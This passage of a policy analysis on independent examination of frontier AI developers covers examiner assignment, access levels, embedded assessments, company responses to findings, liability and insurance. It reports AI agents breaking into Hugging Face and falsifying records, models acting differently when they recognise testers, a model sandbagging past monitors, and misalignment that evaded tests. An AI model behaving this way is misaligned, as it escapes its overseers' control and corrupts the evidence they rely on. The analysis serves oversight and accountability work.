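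The fund would pay IVOs for finishing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. This differs from Gujarat's bonus for accuracy, though the quality of an IVO's past work would affect its future assignments. The fund would also keep a reserve to pay for repeat examinations, which neither the developer nor the original examiner could block.

Parts of this arrangement have precedents. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the government's review of their products. Companies with publicly traded shares pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. Those companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the board is a precedent for compulsory fees and repeat checks but not for having someone else assign the examiner.

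The fees have to be compulsory. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts the company has removed or left up. This partly protects the board if it displeases Meta, but the money was meant to last six years, and the board depends on Meta for more. A voluntary fund for AI examinations would have a similar weakness. A developer could stop paying after a bad report, and the fund's administrator would know this when choosing the next examiner.

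### Assignment without a fund

A regulator could instead choose the examiner and make the developer pay. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to be reviewed by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays in both cases.

Having the developer pay an examiner it can't choose, at a fee it can't negotiate, would be simpler to set up than a fund and might achieve most of the same benefit. The developer would have little to offer in return for leniency. It could still dispute invoices or pay late, so the regulator would need to collect the money in advance. Much of the benefit would disappear if the developer appointed the examiner, as the British rules allow.

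The fee also has to cover the work. In Gujarat, the new rate was almost twice what factories had been paying, and more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed. A low price was a warning sign under the old system, and it could be one for AI too. If examiners published their fees and the hours they spent, outsiders could question an assessment of catastrophic risk that took only a week.

### A standards body run by the industry

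Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. Such a body could write common tests and decide who is qualified to run them. It could pay enough to attract people from AI companies, which a government agency with pay limits often can't do, and it could probably change its tests faster than a legislature can change a law.

The independence of an AI standards body would depend on who controlled it. An industry body can be weak, as Responsible Care was at first, or have inspectors and a regulator behind it, as INPO did in nuclear power. If an AI standards body accredited examiners but let each developer hire the one it preferred, the main problem would remain. If the body assigned examiners instead, the developers on its board could still collectively favour easy tests, since they would all have to pass them.

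### Rules on conflicts of interest

The mildest remedy leaves the choice with the developer but restricts who it can choose. Kalkar and colleagues endorse barring people from examining a developer if they or their immediate family own shares in it. They also want to bar IVOs from selling advice to the companies they examine. American law has put similar limits on financial auditors since 2002. Its cooling-off rule also generally bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if a senior finance executive at the company worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year.

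A developer could adopt these rules immediately and at little cost. They prevent some of the worst conflicts, such as an examiner hoping for a job at the company or a much larger consulting contract. But they don't affect the examiner's wish to be hired again. Gujarat, for example, limited auditors to three years with the same factory, but auditors who followed the rule could still attract other factories by building a reputation for leniency. Readers who are told about a conflict also rarely know how far to discount the result. They would learn more from a list of every examiner the developer approached, especially if it showed who turned the work down and on what terms.

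### Delay, scarce examiners and politics

Developers can fairly object that assignment takes time. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between the leading companies' model releases. If a committee took three weeks to collect bids and two weeks to choose an examiner, more than half of that time would be gone before testing began. A panel for disputes over access or results could add weeks. Companies would then face pressure to release models before the examination was finished, or to call a new model a minor update.

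The committee could avoid much of this delay by assigning an examiner to a developer for a fixed period instead of for one model. The examiner would then already know the developer's systems when a new model was ready. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about a client, as with a large company's accounts. The disadvantage is familiarity, which seems to have made credit rating agencies more generous to long-standing clients. An assignment of two years with no renewal might be a reasonable compromise, but nobody has tested it for AI.

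The shortage of examiners is harder to solve. In the trial around Ahmedabad and Surat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second. Kalkar and colleagues, by contrast, describe the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. Suppose only three organisations can test a model's ability to help with biological weapons, and one of them has recently worked for the developer. The draw is then between the other two, and the one not drawn is the only one left to do the repeat check. Assigning the examiner also doesn't help if both share the developer's assumptions about which risks matter, which they may, since people in this field often know each other and think alike.

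Steady, compulsory funding would probably attract more people to the work. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and new entrants. Until there are enough examiners, government institutes could do the repeat checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But strict conflict-of-interest rules could make the shortage worse in the short run by excluding the people with the most experience.

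Whoever assigns the examiners also gains power over the companies. An official could send a friendly examiner to an ally and a hostile one to a critic, and easily defend either choice on technical grounds. Political donations make this a realistic worry. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, who has said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Companies can also try to influence the rules examiners apply. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

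A lottery among qualified examiners would limit this power, because nobody could choose the examiner for a particular case. Officials could still influence the result by controlling who was on the list of qualified examiners. Fixed terms, published criteria and a right of appeal for rejected examiners would make that harder, as would having a body outside government keep the list. The Gujarat trial offers no evidence on how well such protections work, because Duflo and colleagues' team assigned the auditors and had no need to win elections or please factory owners.

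## What can outside examiners verify, and do companies act on their findings?

Even an examiner whom the developer neither chose nor paid can judge only what the developer lets them see. With an ordinary account, they can test the public product. If they work inside the company, they might find out whether its staff followed their own rules before a release. Even then, the examination makes people safer only if the developer acts on the findings.

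### What each depth of access allows

Anyone can test a model without the developer's permission, but only once the public has access to it. If an examiner with an ordinary account gets the model to write a working cyberattack, that proves that the model has the ability and that its safeguards can fail. A failed attempt proves much less, because the safeguards may be blocking an ability that someone with a better jailbreak, or a thief with a stolen copy, could use.

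Access before release helps with both problems. The developer lets the examiner test an unreleased version, ideally with its filters off and without the training that makes it refuse. The examiner can then tell whether the model can't do something or merely refuses to. But they have to trust that this version resembles the one the developer will release, and they learn little about how the company uses the model internally.

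An examiner who can read internal documents and interview staff can also check the developer's own work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described several ways to do this in August 2025. The examiner can repeat some of the developer's tests, especially those with results near a danger threshold, which may expose mistakes in how staff ran or scored them. They can ask whether a hacking exercise measures real attacking ability or just puzzle-solving. They can also follow the reasoning from the results to the decision and look for places where staff treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But safeguards may not work in practice as the documents describe.

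In an embedded assessment, examiners can see the safeguards in operation. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that this matters most for risks from a company's own use of its models, which depend on what its AI agents can access and who monitors them. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, but the outsiders would struggle to confirm that the copy was accurate, and it would soon be out of date.

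Brundage and colleagues define their four levels of assurance by how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The table adapts their examples.

| Level | Time | Main access | A possible conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, some internal information | Standard tests found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
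| 2. Moderate | Months | Safety documents, decision records, training samples, interviews across the company | The developer's own results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs, skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years | Any system, decision or member of staff, including the inner workings of every model | The developer has no large training run that it failed to disclose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
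| 4. Very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | The developer kept to an agreed limit, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected the second level to become practical by the middle of the year, and thought the two highest might be possible in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. For a large developer, the shortage of qualified people should be a bigger obstacle to the second level than its cost.

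An audit can be accurate about everything it covered and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor may test a well-protected public model while a riskier one runs inside the company. The developer may later add a tool or relax a filter, so that the audit no longer describes the product. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a single chat may still do harm once software lets it take hundreds of actions by itself. The company may also guard its public service well but leave the model's files easy to steal, which could let thieves run the model without any safeguards.

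METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, done in partnership with OpenAI and dated June 26, 2026. The next day, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert about agents moving through the company's network. Sol turned out to be one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. METR's evaluations measure what a model can do autonomously, so even a perfect one could not have revealed the vulnerability in OpenAI's test environment.

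### How outside testing works now

At the end of 2025, only a few examiners, including government institutes in the UK and the US, had early or privileged access, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers have experimented with showing government testers a model's written reasoning and some internal documents. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outside testing is particularly useful in classified subjects, where developers may lack the data or expertise. But governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and to adapt as quickly as the technology changes.

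Private evaluators mostly work by agreement with the developer. METR labels most of its recent evaluations as partnerships, although in 2025 it tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement.

Outside examiners often have little time to test a model, as when the UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 and METR tested Mythos 5. Attackers can keep looking for weaknesses after the launch, so a favourable result from a short test is weak evidence of safety, though a short test can still find an obvious danger. Readers often can't tell how short the test was.

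Brundage and colleagues write that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, and often leave out their methods. Evaluators' contracts are usually confidential, so readers can't tell whether a developer asked for changes. METR got better terms for a report on the risks of internal AI use in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information and let it publish without their approval. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that the published report leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission.

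Results also go out of date. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, settings and uses that the examiner tested, and that a new version needs a new assessment. In practice, most assessments cover a system at a single point in time, and developers frequently update their systems without having them reassessed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that every audit should list the assumptions behind its conclusions, and that a conclusion should lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. For example, a conclusion that assumed a model had no internet access would lapse when the developer connected the model to the internet.

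### Examiners inside the company

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR thought at least one would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

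METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, did the second at OpenAI in July and August, after the Hugging Face breach. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but stayed for six. With about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation, and those agents had falsified some of the remaining records.

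Both assessments produced information that nobody could have got from a public account, but their length and scope were closer to the first level of assurance than to the third. An examiner working inside a company may see only a small part of it for a few days, so readers need to know the terms of the visit to judge how much it proves.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promises but warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo Research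 is an evaluator and may gain work from such arrangements, but its warning is reasonable.

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and its examiners must settle in advance, the first of which is what to examine. They would start with the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can access, and whether the models pursue the aims their developers intended, including during training.

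Charnock and colleagues recommend that examiners combine direct testing, interviews and documents so they can check each against the others. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). Staff may be guarded with an examiner in the room, but a developer would find it harder to coach hundreds of employees than to choose which documents to share.

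The next two questions are when an assessment happens and how long it lasts. If the developer chooses the date each time, it may invite examiners when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the company time to prepare. Reviews after an incident or a major change depend on the developer admitting that one has occurred. Unannounced visits, which are normal in food inspection, avoid these problems but are awkward to arrange when every visitor needs security clearance. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer to have examiners present continuously. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present.

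Examiners with a permanent desk at the company may also lose their independence. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who go to staff drinks on Friday nights become friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Credit rating agencies' experience with long-standing clients suggests that the concern is serious. Examiners could rotate, or colleagues who never visit the company could review their conclusions, but both options require staff that evaluation groups may not have.

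The fifth question is what terms examiners work under. Charnock and colleagues want examiners to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and developers to give reasons when they refuse a request. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, would exclude evaluators that a developer owns or governs, or that do other significant business with it. It also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree. This would help with close judgments, like the one on Mythos 5 and novel weapons, because readers could see whether competent people with the same evidence reached different conclusions.

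The sixth question, publication, is probably the most contentious. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. Under Amodei's narrower proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive material, and other parties' confidential information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any such right defeats the purpose. That goes too far, since a detailed account of an unfixed weakness would help attackers. But "commercially sensitive" could cover a lot. Charnock and colleagues propose that examiners publish detailed reports at least every quarter, keep editorial control, and state whether the removals affect their conclusions.

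The last question is where an examiner can take a serious finding if the company ignores it. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the weaknesses METR found in March, but METR's public account describes no formal procedure for handling a refusal. Charnock and colleagues propose that findings go to a named senior employee, then to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in the worst cases to a government. A government would need legal powers to do much with such a report.

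Developers reasonably object that embedded examiners may overhear trade secrets and that courts can demand the examiners' reports. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. As long as embedding is voluntary, developers that keep examiners out avoid this risk and gain an advantage over those that invite them in. Confidentiality agreements and company-managed devices can protect trade secrets, but only a rule that applies to every developer would remove that advantage.

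### Limits that access does not remove

Developers and outside examiners use similar methods, with many of the same weaknesses. One is the difficulty of elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities. A model's score depends partly on the software around it, which OpenAI calls the harness and which affects how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. The developer may have spent months improving its harness, while an examiner with two weeks has to use a simpler one. If the examiner then finds the model less capable than the developer did, the result may reflect the simpler harness more than the model's abilities.

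Examiners also make fewer attempts than attackers. Suppose a jailbreak works once in every 100 tries. An examiner who makes 100 independent attempts has a 37% chance of never seeing it work (0.99^100 = 0.366). That examiner could accurately report that the jailbreak never worked, even though an attacker who automates 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed.

A more troubling weakness is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce reported an experiment that kept the tasks the same but varied who the model thought it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but when the person appeared to work for an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads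 Transluce, told Krywko that this recognition is no longer visible in newer models.

If this result holds up, embedding could slightly increase the risk that a model behaves more carefully for examiners than for strangers, because embedded examiners may use an employee's account. Examiners could guard against this by running some tests through ordinary customer accounts.

Charnock and colleagues cite several other warnings. During one stretch of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. OpenAI found that its Astra model could follow instructions to do badly on tests without being caught by monitors designed to detect this, though the finding doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted. At Anthropic, automated alignment tests failed to detect severe misalignment in a model known as Hacker-Opus, even though the model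 was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

Deeper access gives examiners some ways around this. They can test copies of the model saved during training, because a bad tendency that is visible halfway through may be hidden by the end. They can also read records of real work, where the model is less likely to detect a test. Chiodo favours sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of past use don't help anticipate new problems. Both are right, so an examiner would want to use samples alongside tests of situations that haven't come up yet.

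Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims about this that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Companies do publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. An auditor could then verify that a company ran every test correctly and reported every score honestly, without learning whether the model is safe.

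Outside examiners are most reliable on questions of fact, such as whether a jailbreak works, whether a monitoring system covers a particular group of agents, or whether staff followed the release rules. They can offer only an informed opinion on whether a model will behave well next year. They make a mistaken safety clearance less likely only if they catch problems the developer's own tests miss, so an examiner who designs new tests may contribute more than one who repeats the developer's.

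### Do companies respond?

In November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, the most systematic evidence on this question. They collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

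Most of these did not call for a response. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings, meaning that they rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own public safety frameworks. Using these frameworks was sensible because a developer can't easily dismiss a danger that its industry has already promised to manage. The researchers had also set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 findings met them.

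Each of the 179 findings was checked for a specific and proportionate public response. To qualify, a company had to take a particular step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to document the step publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously would not qualify. Twenty-five findings had a qualifying response, and the other 154 (86%) did not.

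Governments did little to fill the gap. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

The study counts no response if a developer fixed a problem without announcing it, or announced the fix without mentioning the outside report, so the 86% figure is not the share of dangers that companies ignored. Developers sometimes have good reasons not to announce a fix, since describing it can show attackers where to look for similar weaknesses. A company may also have already been working on the problem, withdrawn the model, or concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the examiner was mistaken. Companies had at most about three months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study came out.

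Other research that relies on public documents has the same problem. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, warns that its method probably underestimates what those companies do. It suggests using surveys and interviews to find unpublished practices, and incident reports or enforcement actions as independent evidence.

Still, the picture would be reassuring only if companies had privately dealt with many of the findings. If they dealt with half of the 154 findings this way, they acted on 57% of all 179. To reach 90%, they would need to have privately dealt with about 136 of the 154. That is possible, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

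The count could also make the companies look better than they should. A documented safeguard may not work. The study also covers only published findings, and developers can sometimes block publication of an examiner's worst results. But developers may act most readily on private findings from before a release, because they can still change the model without embarrassment. Judging whether a response is proportionate also takes some discretion, and Casper co-wrote the papers on auditing and embedded assessments, which both argue for more outside scrutiny. A more sceptical team might have judged some responses differently, but that seems unlikely to account for most of the 154.

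Companies sometimes make changes, as Anthropic did after METR's assessment in March. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI has extended that monitoring since the tests began, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

The Belfer Center team compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that companies would respond more consistently if AI had formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, as those industries do. Charnock and colleagues propose something similar for embedded assessments. The developer would publish which recommendations it accepts, how it will carry them out and why it rejects any important ones, and then report on its progress.

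A duty to reply to findings would add little work compared with the examination. A developer might have 60 days to say whether it had fixed a problem, planned to fix it or disputed the finding, with sensitive details going only to a regulator. The examiner could then test the repair. Companies could still disagree, but they would have to give reasons that other experts could assess. A developer that had quietly fixed most of its problems would benefit from this rule, because outsiders currently can't distinguish it from one that did nothing.

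## Do liability and insurance make safety determinations more careful?

A developer that ignores an examiner's warning may still be liable, meaning legally responsible for compensating the people it harms. The threat of a lawsuit gives the developer a financial reason to judge the risk correctly, because it could have to pay for part of the harm to others. Liability creates this incentive without requiring anyone to inspect a model in advance.

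### How much of the harm a company expects to pay for

Suppose a developer can spend $40 million on precautions that would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.2%. The expected harm would fall from $100 million to $20 million, a saving of $80 million, so the precautions are worth twice their cost. A company that expected to pay for all the harm would take them. A company that expected to pay for only 30% of it would skip them, because they would save it only $24 million. To break even, it would have to expect to pay for half the harm.

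The share can easily fall to 30%. A company can't pay out more than it has, so one worth $8 billion could cover at most 80% of the harm. Victims might be able to prove that the model caused their losses in only 60% of cases. If the company also pays damages ten years later and discounts future costs at 5% a year, it values each dollar at about 61 cents today. Multiplying the three figures gives 29%. Courts could compensate for unproven cases and delay by awarding more in the cases victims win, but larger awards have no effect once the company has run out of money.

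The effect also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Negligence would work slightly better in this example if courts treated the $40 million precautions as reasonable care. A company that took them would owe nothing even after an accident, so it would take them if it otherwise expected to pay for 40% of the harm.

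Courts may not know what reasonable care is for a new technology. Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that they mostly compare a company's conduct with the best practice in its industry. If no developer has taken a precaution, skipping it may not count as negligent, and the first company to adopt it gains no legal protection. Frontier AI has few well-established precautions, and according to an essay in Noema, American law generally makes AI developers liable only if they fail to adopt such precautions and plaintiffs can prove that these would have prevented the harm.

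Strict liability gives developers a reason to take any precaution that works, even one that no court has considered. But it also makes them pay for accidents that nobody could have prevented at a reasonable cost, which could discourage releases whose benefits go mostly to other people.

### Raters and certifiers who could be sued

Before 2010, credit rating agencies usually defeated lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed that July, made it easier for the SEC to punish agencies and for investors to sue an agency that had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a bond properly.

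In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) used 26,625 rating announcements for American corporate bonds between 2006 and 2012 to test whether ratings improved after the law. For otherwise similar companies, the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the law. The odds of a false warning, meaning a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which lowered a bond's price by an average of 1.02% before the law and 0.65% afterwards. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies were protecting themselves. An agency risks a lawsuit if it rates a bond too high, but hardly anyone sues over a rating that is too low.

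The study gives better evidence of this caution's drawbacks than of its benefits. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year of its rating, so the researchers could not test whether the law stopped agencies from giving investment-grade ratings to bonds that soon defaulted, the equivalent of a false clearance. They also left out mortgage securities, where inflated ratings had done the most damage. The caution also harmed companies with low ratings. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that these companies cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies.

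Some extra strictness might be welcome in AI, where wrongly clearing a model as safe could be catastrophic. But a developer or examiner worried about lawsuits could attach the same serious warning to every model, and the warnings would then not help anyone identify the dangerous ones.

Liability might also lead examiners to stop giving opinions. Dodd-Frank exposed the rating agencies to liability as experts if their ratings appeared in the official documents for new bonds, so the agencies refused to let their ratings be used there. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for those securities. A small non-profit that tests AI models would be even less able to risk a claim for billions of dollars than these large, profitable companies were.

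Europe's best-known case about a safety certifier involves breast implants that the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled with industrial-grade silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received them before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had certified the manufacturer. TÜV Rheinland maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants.

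Courts disagreed on whether TÜV was responsible. A French court held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court overturned that ruling in 2015, so hundreds of women had to return their damages (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). The EU's Court of Justice left the question largely to national courts, which apply different rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017). In October 2018, another French ruling went against TÜV. A separate court had already ordered the company to pay a €60 million deposit towards compensation for 20,000 women, or €3,000 each (Medical Xpress, 2018).

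French appeal courts then reached very different results in 2021, and the country's highest court issued four more decisions in May 2023, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). TÜV Rheinland reports in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that it won more than 240 decisions in Germany and lost none.

The main dispute was over how thoroughly a certifier must inspect. TÜV said PIP's fraud was undetectable, but a French court found that a thorough enough inspection could have discovered it, according to the law firm CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. An AI examiner could face the same question if a developer supplied a safer version of a model than the one it released. Courts give a certifier little guidance on how many checks to make when it might owe damages more than a decade later, in one country but not in another. The European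 Commission gave much clearer guidance in 2013, long before the litigation was over, when it recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits and test samples of the product.

### The suits over the Hugging Face breach

No court has yet decided who is liable when an AI agent breaks out of a test. On September 29, 2026, the New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach. According to CNBC reporting cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), the suit appears to be the first public case to try to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems.

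LASST claims that about 700 agents took part in the attack. It alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in knowingly or in "willful blindness", partly by disabling safeguards and giving agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without authorisation. It isn't asking for damages, and Hugging Face isn't part of the case. LASST says it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack, a claim OpenAI will probably contest.

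California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a suit against OpenAI on November 16. Farrell (2026) reports in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent incident* that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly testing a dangerous product without proper oversight and of misleading the public about it. He wants the court to order changes to the company's practices and impose financial penalties. OpenAI said it had been singled out for problems that other major AI companies share. That could be a useful defence in a negligence case, because a court that judged developers by industry practice might struggle to call any one of them careless.

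A recent California law, AB 316, bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm on its own. A plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

An injunction may suit this kind of incident better than damages would. Damages depend on the harm done, and a break-in that does little lasting harm can still reveal a serious danger. If OpenAI only had to pay for Hugging Face's losses, it might pay far less than it would cost to contain its agents properly. A company also can't treat an injunction as an ordinary business expense, because a judge can punish it for disobeying.

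The European Union is making it easier for individuals to win damages. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly includes software and AI systems. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury, or damage to private property or data. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the victim may only have to show that this is likely. Companies can't use the directive to claim for their own losses, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. In many countries, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, an exception that could cover many defects in new AI models.

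### When a certificate helps in court

Some legislators want to give developers legal protection if they pass an outside check. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a version of California's SB 813 that would have shielded developers from liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. That version did not pass. Connecticut's pilot offers weaker protection, since a certificate can help a company in court but doesn't rule out liability.

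Suppose the developer in the earlier example expects to pay for 60% of any harm, and a certificate would reduce that share to 30%. The table shows the developer's expected costs under strict liability.

| Developer's choice | Precautions | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions, no certificate | $0 | $60 million | $60 million |
| Precautions, no certificate | $40 million | $12 million | $52 million |
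| Precautions and a certificate | $40 million | $6 million | $46 million |
| A certificate without precautions | $0 | $30 million | $30 million |

Without certificates, the developer takes the precautions, because $52 million is less than $60 million. If the certifier insists on them, the protection gives the developer one more reason to be careful. But if a lenient certifier approves the model without them, the developer saves another $16 million by skipping them. In that case, the protection makes the public less safe than if certificates had no legal effect.

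If developers choose their own certifiers, legal protection makes it more profitable to shop for a lenient one. Connecticut's approach is less risky than full legal protection because a victim could still try to persuade the court that the examination was poor.

### Insurers in place of hired examiners

AI Frontiers' essay argues that states should require developers to carry liability insurance instead of letting them hire their own certifiers. An insurer has a financial stake in its judgment because it may have to pay for an accident if it clears an unsafe model, while a hired examiner that makes the same mistake keeps its fee.

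Insurance can solve the problem of limited assets. Suppose a company can pay only 30% of a $10 billion harm, but the law requires it to insure against all of it. An insurer that can see whether the company has taken precautions would charge at least $100 million without them and perhaps $20 million with them. The precautions cost $40 million and would save the company $80 million in premiums.

If the insurer can't tell whether a company is careful, it charges the same either way, and the company saves nothing by taking care. Without insurance, taking care would have saved it $24 million, so insurance has weakened its incentive. Economists call the loss of care that comes from being insured moral hazard. Compulsory insurance therefore helps only if insurers can recognise careful companies and reward them.

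Once insurers have sold a policy, every accident they prevent saves them money, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, and lower risks let them offer cheaper policies and win customers. Their record is mixed, though. According to studies cited by Trout, insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but has sometimes worsened frequent, minor pollution. In another study, American drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer.

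Insurance against hacking is a discouraging precedent. It took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' security, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurers likewise can't see which AI models a business runs or whether its controls exist.

Frontier developers are few and large, so an insurer could afford to examine each one closely. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants, employs its own nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. An AI insurer could also hire specialist examiners. They would work for a client that loses money if an unsafe system is cleared, which might make them stricter, just as the auditors who imagined working for an investor were stricter.

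The developer chooses and pays the insurer unless the law prevents it. Insurers competing for a new market may charge too little to win customers and collect data. An underwriter who sells cheap cover against harms that will take years to appear can also leave the losses to a successor, and so has little to lose personally even though the insurer's money is at risk.

### What kind of insurance to require

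Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could benefit from compulsory insurance, although it did not fund the study. Trout is nevertheless sceptical of a simple requirement to buy cover. If the law required many companies to buy policies of around $100 million against a wide range of harms, insurers would concentrate on small, frequent accidents and exclude catastrophes wherever they could. Large developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, and so would still be certifying themselves.

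Trout would instead require only the leading developers to insure against specific catastrophes, for $2 billion or more each, and would forbid captives. Because ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer this coverage, developers would have to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. If they failed to agree, the government could force insurance companies to provide the coverage jointly.

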